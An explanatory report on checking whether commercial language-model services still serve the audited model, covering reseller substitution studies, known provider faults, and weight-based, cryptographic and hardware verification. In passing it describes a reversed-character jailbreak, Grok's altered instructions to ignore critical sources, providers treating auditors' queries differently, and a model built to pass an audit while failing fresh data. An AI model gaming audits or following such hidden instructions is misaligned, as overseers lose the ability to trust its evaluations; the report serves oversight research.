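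The later study used border prompts, for which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers. Chauvin and colleagues searched for such prompts on 131 endpoints, but monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection. They tested each of the 53 daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the first study, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the second study monitored cheap endpoints, used a different alarm rule and found only a few changes.

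One of the eight changes has a confirmed cause. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, and recorded this in its public changelog. Six days earlier, the changelog had announced that requests for one version of DeepSeek V3 would go to its successor. The monitoring flagged that version at two other providers, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and Chauvin and colleagues suspect that both providers made a similar switch. They offer no explanation for the other five changes.

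### Resellers

Some companies don't offer their models in every country, so resellers sell access to them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the term "shadow API" for a resale service that uses its own credentials, gets around regional restrictions and doesn't document where it sends requests. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

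The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed because the closest match was not the claimed model. Another three (12.5%) matched the claimed model, but their answers were at least 25% further from its stored profile than the official service's answers were.

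The 11 failures differ in kind:

| Closest match | Endpoints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A small, unrelated open model | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B at two resellers |
| A stronger or newer relative | 4 | GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5 |
| Another DeepSeek version or mode | 3 | The reasoning mode matched the ordinary chat mode at two resellers |

LLMmap matched the two GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, but this match is doubtful. GLM-4-9B has only nine billion parameters, yet the endpoints scored just 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition maths problems. LLMmap also returns the nearest model in its database even if none is close, and the endpoints' answers were far from every stored profile. The results are stronger evidence that the endpoints differed from the official GPT-5 than that they ran GLM-4-9B.

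The number of false alarms among the 11 failures depends on LLMmap's error rate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested the tool on three honest and three dishonest endpoints that they had set up themselves, and measured a false-alarm rate of 3%. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure. But Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest commercial endpoints, which would mean seven or eight failures among 24. When they varied the system prompt, the temperature and the reference material added to each request, LLMmap raised false alarms in 19 of 30 trials. Fang and colleagues had an interest in the result because they were comparing LLMmap with their own method, but a reseller could easily add a system prompt or use different settings.

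The second check in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a token-matching test, has the same problem. It found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons between resellers and official services. But in Fang and colleagues' trials with varied settings, it flagged honest endpoints 29 times out of 30.

The official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, but the version at each of the three resellers answered only about 37% correctly, a difference too large to dismiss as noise. LLMmap still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash each time, so a test that only identifies the model would have passed these services despite the drop in accuracy. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or limited the model's reasoning to save money.

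Safety results also differed between the official service and the resellers. One attack disguises a harmful request by reversing its characters. On a scale where 1 is the most harmful, answers from the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and those from the resellers scored 0.67 to 0.68. An auditor who tested the model through a reseller would have underestimated how well this attack works on the official service.

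Fang and colleagues checked resellers with their questions about obscure facts. The test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of them for Claude models. If all 28 had served the model they claimed to, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged one or two. Two of the seven flags were close to the threshold, but others were far above it. At one reseller, 48% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the stored ones, compared with 4% when the researchers asked the reference model again. The test flagged none of the 13 endpoints for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

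Fang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at seven resellers that offered each model at two prices. Their test flagged the cheaper version of Opus at five resellers and the more expensive version at one. For Sonnet, it flagged the cheaper version at two and the more expensive version at one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had found no link between price and loss of accuracy, but they compared different models at different resellers. Fang and colleagues' result is more informative about price because they compared two prices for the same model at the same reseller.

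### Gateways

Lin and colleagues asked ten gateways 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events, repeating each question five times. They had trained a classifier on answers from the official services, using features such as correctness, length, formatting and the number of reasoning steps. The table shows the share of answers that the classifier attributed to the claimed model.

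| Claimed model | Gateways offering it | Lowest share | Highest share | Official service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 47% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 13% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 55% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 58% | 97% | 97% |

Lin and colleagues set no pass mark, so the study doesn't report what share of gateways failed. For GPT-5, five of nine gateways reached at least 89%, one reached 71% and three were below 50%. The gateway with the lowest share for GPT-5 also had the lowest share for GPT-4o and the most erratic response times.

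A gateway that shortens answers or adds its own instructions changes the features that the classifier uses, so a share of 13% doesn't mean that the gateway sent the other 87% of requests to another model. Lin and colleagues validated the classifier only on official services, which don't make such changes. Fang and colleagues later tried the method on 12 honest endpoints and saw no false alarms, but they didn't test it with different prompts and settings.

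The researchers also held 25-turn conversations to see whether each service remembered what the user had said earlier. One gateway's GPT-4o mini remembered more than the official version. In the final checks, it recalled the user's latest stated preference four times out of five, compared with once for the official version, and its own assigned identity four times out of five, compared with twice. The gateway might have been running a better model or managing the conversation differently. For GPT-4o, the same gateway was apparently serving the right model, since the classifier recognised 90% of its answers, but it charged 63% more than its published prices implied.

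### Changes with a known cause

When a company explains a change, one can ask whether an output test would have caught it. Three faults affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its own evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

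The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during the worst hour of 31 August. If a verifier had sent 200 independent requests in early August, the chance that none reached a wrong server would have been 20%. In the worst hour, about 32 of the 200 would have reached one.

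Even then, a test might not have detected the fault. The misdirected requests still went to Claude Sonnet 4, so many of the answers may have looked normal. The service also tended to send a user's later requests to the same server, so a verifier's requests would not have been a random sample of the traffic. A test with a few hundred requests would probably have missed the fault in its first weeks, but might have caught it if run during its peak.

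The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A verifier could have found this by counting such characters, because a working model almost never produces them in that context. Anthropic has since added a similar check to its own deployment process.

The third fault, in a compiler, sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. It depended on how many requests a server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4 even with full access to its own systems, so an outside verifier would have needed luck to find it.

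Sending the same prompts to Claude through Anthropic and through Google Cloud, then comparing the answers, might have helped a verifier detect these faults without needing any stored answers. The routing fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud, and the fault that produced foreign characters didn't affect outside platforms at all. A difference between platforms could not have confirmed Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

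Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed three times in 2025 because the instructions for its version on the social network X were altered. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI and one of its founders blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Users brought all three to light. In February, people asked Grok for its instructions and found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In July, it posted antisemitic messages after an update that, by xAI's account, was active for 16 hours.

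An output test could have caught the May incident easily, because the replies were wrong even on unrelated subjects. The February change was harder to find with ordinary questions because it affected only a narrow topic. The July update did not last long enough to meet the border-prompt study's four-day rule. In all three cases, the verifier would also have had to test Grok on X, because these changes to the chatbot's instructions might not have appeared in the API, which Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor xAI's models.

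The clearest success for an output test in real-world use came when the monitoring flagged Together AI's endpoint for the Mistral model. The provider's changelog confirmed that it had redirected the old model name to another model in January 2026. Together AI had announced the switch, so a correct alarm about substitution does not necessarily mean that the provider deceived its users.

### The limits of field evidence

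Outside these few cases, nobody knows which alarms were correct. Researchers therefore have to rely on error rates from controlled experiments, and the LLMmap results show how much those rates can differ between experiments. Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence if the same harmless setting can trigger both. The official reference can also change. If a company updates its model while a reseller still serves the previous version, the reseller's answers will differ from the official ones, even though the reseller once served exactly what it advertised.

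The shares of flagged services also don't describe the whole market. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues chose three resellers that were popular, accessible and offered all the models they wanted to test, and they don't extend their findings to the other 14. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of the 28 endpoints they tested. Those endpoints weren't a random sample, and several belonged to the same reseller, so the true share is more uncertain than the range of about 11% to 45% that a random sample would give.

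Flagging an endpoint does not prove fraud. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call an endpoint's claim deceptive if the endpoint is sold as one model but its answers match another, and they note that this doesn't establish what the operator intended. The operator may be passing requests to a supplier that has misled it, since 11 of the 17 resellers in the study use open-source software that makes it easy to resell access again. To show fraud, an investigator would need evidence of what the seller knew and promised, such as contracts, routing records or internal messages.

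The accused services have had little chance to respond. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their study, because a warning could have led them to change their behaviour. Lin and colleagues withheld the names of the services they tested, as did Fang and colleagues. Withholding names protects honest companies from false accusations, but prevents customers from avoiding suspect services and other researchers from repeating the tests.

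## What the verifier must assume, and what other evidence adds

When an output test flags a commercial service, more answers from that service rarely show why. Only the provider can supply the internal evidence that could explain the result. Every output test also depends on assumptions about the provider and the reference sample that the answers alone can't confirm, and internal evidence helps check those too.

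### Four assumptions behind every output test

The verifier must assume that the model shown at certification is the real one. Yao and Juarez, whose detectors rely on this assumption, consider it realistic where a law or contract penalises a provider for showing the auditor a different model. They also suggest adding simple challenge-response checks during certification. If the auditor ran its safety tests on one model and took its reference sample from another, the second model would pass every later check even though nobody had tested its safety.

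The reference sample must also be authentic when the verifier uses it, perhaps months after certification. If the verifier uses the developer's own endpoint as its reference and that endpoint has since changed, the test may flag an honest reseller or pass one that has made the same change. An auditor can prevent this by storing the certification sample with its date, settings and a digital signature.

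The verifier must assume that the provider treats the verifier's requests like everyone else's. Otherwise, a pass applies only to the answers the verifier received. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that test queries more sensitive to changes than ordinary inputs are also easier to recognise, so a provider could treat them differently. Unequal treatment can also be accidental, such as when a service routes requests by region or server load.

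Finally, the tested prompts have to resemble real use, because the limit on harmful outputs holds only for the prompts in the test. If an auditor tests a service in English and most users write in Thai, those users may learn very little from a correct pass.

### Checks by someone who holds the weights

While a language model produces a token, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers called activations, which contain much more information about the model than the token does. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider stores a compact fingerprint of these numbers with each answer. A verifier with the same weights runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the answer, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together.

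The comparison tolerates small rounding differences between processors, and the fingerprint takes up less than a thousandth of the space the activations would. In their experiments, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But matching activations show only that the certified model processed the text, not how the provider chose each token.

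*DiFR* includes a check of that choice. A computer's random draws are determined by a starting number, the seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can repeat them. One way to draw a token is to add a random amount to each token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed gives random amounts of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the service should return the second token. Rounding might change these totals by a few thousandths, which matters only if they are almost equal. If the service returned the first token, rounding could not explain it, because that token's total is 0.3 lower.

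The token check reliably detects wrong configurations using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, or about 20 to 40 answers of 250 tokens each, so its verdict applies to the whole batch and not to each answer. The provider doesn't have to change its software but must coordinate the seed with the verifier. DiFR also has an activation check, which needs no seed and can detect small quantization errors from a single token. The paper recommends using both checks for the most critical uses.

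A tolerance for rounding leaves some room for small deviations. Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to remove the need for this tolerance by reproducing the rounding exactly. Cankaya predicted the exact results of language-model calculations run with unmodified serving software on four types of Nvidia processor from different generations. A verifier could then demand an exact match even without owning the provider's type of processor, as long as it knew the conditions under which the provider ran the model.

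Only a verifier that has the weights and the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions, can run these checks. They suit a developer who wants to check a company that hosts its model, or an auditor who kept a copy. Most of the computation is running the model again on the answers being checked. A customer of a closed model can't run the checks and would have to trust the auditor's report.

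### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show a customer that the audited model produced an output, even if the customer doesn't have the weights or trust the provider. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that uses a private model to decide claims. During the audit, the company publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the weights. The commitment doesn't reveal the weights, but the company can't later claim that it stands for different ones. The auditor can sign the commitment, which ties the certificate to one set of weights. With each later decision, the company supplies a proof that the committed model produced it from the customer's data. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the model.

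Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation because the verifier tests random combinations of the numbers. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. To test the claim that *AB* = *C*, the verifier can draw a random vector *r* and check whether

$$A(Br)=Cr.$$

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Modern proof systems extend the idea so that the verifier doesn't need to see the matrices and is much less likely to accept a false claim. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts that probability at about 2<sup>−103</sup>.

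The table compares three systems. FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

| System | Model | Time to create a proof | Size of proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17 seconds |
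| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

Proofs are now practical for very large models, but producing one still takes much more computing than producing the answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much computing per GPU as ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

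The two newer systems also prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request, the most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. It does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a shorter reply. Sable checks every token, the random draws and the point where the reply ends but, unlike FlashProve, does not hide the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

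Both systems must replace the model's rounded decimal arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. Sable's version picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of texts. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and school maths. The proof doesn't apply to the original model, only to the whole-number version, so an auditor should test that version.

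Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, avoids the conversion. The provider serves the model as usual and later proves that a random sample of the calculations was correct to within normal rounding. If a share *σ* of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random samples all miss it is

$$(1-\sigma)^k.$$

By default, *σ* is 0.5, so the proof doesn't rule out that just under half of the work was wrong. Lowering *σ* to 0.1 raises the number of samples needed in each of three groups of calculations from 105 to 691, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. The method is still slow, taking 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

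Another shortcut is to disclose the calculations along one path through the network. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider can commit to all the intermediate results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in about six milliseconds, and the client can check the 3.4 MB proof in 12 milliseconds. The method is fast because the client checks only part of the calculation, but this makes the guarantee weaker, and the proof reveals the weights along the path.

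These proofs rest mainly on mathematics, but the software must also be written correctly. The FlashProve team proved properties of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But as Pogorelec notes, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware needs much less computation than a proof, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A trusted execution environment is a part of the machine that isolates a program from all other software, including the operator's. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how a customer can check the measurement. The customer sends a fresh random number, receives a signed document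 containing that number and the measurement, and compares the measurement with the expected one. The document also contains the program's encryption key, so the customer knows that the connection leads to the measured program.

Nvidia has extended this protection to its graphics processors, which run most language models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the system encrypts the links between processors and checks both the main processor and the graphics processors before it releases any keys. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested Llama 3 8B on one older H100 processor and found that the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with a single request. Users waited 9% to 16% longer for the first token.

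A matching measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that the measurement is useful only if someone has audited the source code and others can rebuild exactly the same program from it. The measurement must also cover the weights, or the provider could load a different model into the approved software.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) states that the strength of the evidence depends on the hardware and on an up-to-date list of approved measurements. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee for the H100. That exclusion matters because a provider may have physical access to the machines.

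### Proving the weights and proving the service

Users deal with a whole service, which can change even if the weights don't. In June 2026, a tester sent 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through both Google's own API and the gateway OpenRouter. The prompts, visible settings and model name were the same, and the two requests in each pair were sent at the same time. According to the median of 11 AI graders, 57% of the answers through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% through Google. In a later test, two routes that reported the same dated version of the model also gave different results.

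This is a single case with one model name, one gateway and one answer per prompt on each route. When the tester repeated the 100 prompts through OpenRouter three days later, 36 decisions to comply or refuse changed, although the total number of refusals stayed the same. The tester could not determine whether the routes used different weights, hidden instructions or other software. If only the instructions differed, a proof covering just the weights would have been valid on both routes.

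The provider can include more in the commitment. FlashProve-Next covers hidden prompts and the sampling rule, but leaves out user-chosen sampling settings and content from other models, such as a separate safety classifier. Secure hardware can cover a system prompt or filter that is part of the measured software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* applies attestation to the router that forwards requests, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers it for the safety filters around an AI agent. Each part needs its own check unless one measurement covers them all.

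Even complete proof that the service hasn't changed wouldn't show that the audit was right. Luck and colleagues produced a model that passed a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy on the auditor's test data but was less than 30% accurate on fresh examples of the same kind. The weights were the same in both tests, and the proof was correct for the data it covered. Of nine published certification methods they examined, six were at least partly vulnerable to this. To prevent this, they use test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the provider should commit to the model before seeing the auditor's questions.

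### Which changes each kind of evidence can reveal

The table assumes that each method works as intended. For output tests, it also assumes that the provider treats the verifier like other users.

| Change | Output test | Check with a copy of the weights | Proof of inference | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model answers every request | Usually, but less often for close relatives | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the measurement covers the weights |
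| Another model answers a few requests | Only with enough answers | Yes, if the verifier checks one of those answers | Yes, if the verifier demands a proof for one of them | Yes, if the customer checks each connection |
| Lower numerical precision | Sometimes | Yes, most easily from activations | Yes, if the change exceeds the permitted rounding | Yes, if the measurement covers the weights and settings |
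| New system prompt | If it affects the tested answers | Yes, if the verifier knows the approved prompt | Only if the commitment covers the prompt | Only if the measurement covers the prompt |
| New filter or routing outside the model | If it affects the tested answers | Usually not | Usually not | Only for the parts it measures |
| Backdoor added to the weights after the audit | Rarely | If it changes the activations or tokens in a checked answer | Yes, if the proof covers the whole calculation | Yes, if the measurement covers the weights |
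| Harmful behaviour that the audit missed | No | No | No | No |

Output tests can reveal a change in a filter or system prompt that a proof of the weights would miss. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that judging a model from its output alone is unreliable. That is a fair objection to using outputs as proof of identity, but changes in the surrounding software first affect users through the outputs.

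### From a cheap alarm to a costlier check

An auditor can run a cheap output test first and use more expensive checks mainly on the services it flags. Suppose an auditor monitors 1,000 services, of which 50 have changed, with a test that detects 80% of changed services and wrongly flags 5% of unchanged ones. The test flags 40 of the changed services and about 48 of the others. The auditor then needs about 88 expensive checks instead of 1,000, and these checks can clear the providers flagged by mistake. The test misses the other ten changed services, so the auditor should also check some unflagged services.

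After an alarm, the auditor can repeat the output test with new prompts to rule out a chance result, then ask the provider for stronger evidence, such as proofs or measurements. If this evidence is valid, the auditor can look for a change in the parts it doesn't cover, such as the system prompt, and repeat the affected safety tests. If the provider can't produce valid evidence, the auditor should no longer assume that the certificate applies. A technical fault could also explain the lack of valid evidence, although Song's design aims to limit an honest service to at most one failed proof in about a million responses.

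Random proofs are especially useful against partial substitution. If another model answers 5% of requests, the chance that *k* randomly chosen answers all come from the certified model is 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>. With 59 answers, this is just under 5%, so an auditor who demands a proof for each has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the provider can't prove. At Sable's price, the proofs would cost about $4. When a close relative of the certified model answered 5% of requests, API-TAIL's detection rate was far below 95%. The auditor has to choose the answers at random after the provider has given them, and the provider must have served the version that the proof covers.

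Few auditors could follow this procedure today. According to noze, companies can mainly show an auditor a log of requests from their live services, and Amazon's Bedrock doesn't record one unless the customer turns it on. The auditor and provider therefore need to agree on the stronger evidence at certification. Unless the provider published a commitment or the auditor recorded a measurement at that time, a proof produced after an alarm can't show that the deployed model is the audited one.
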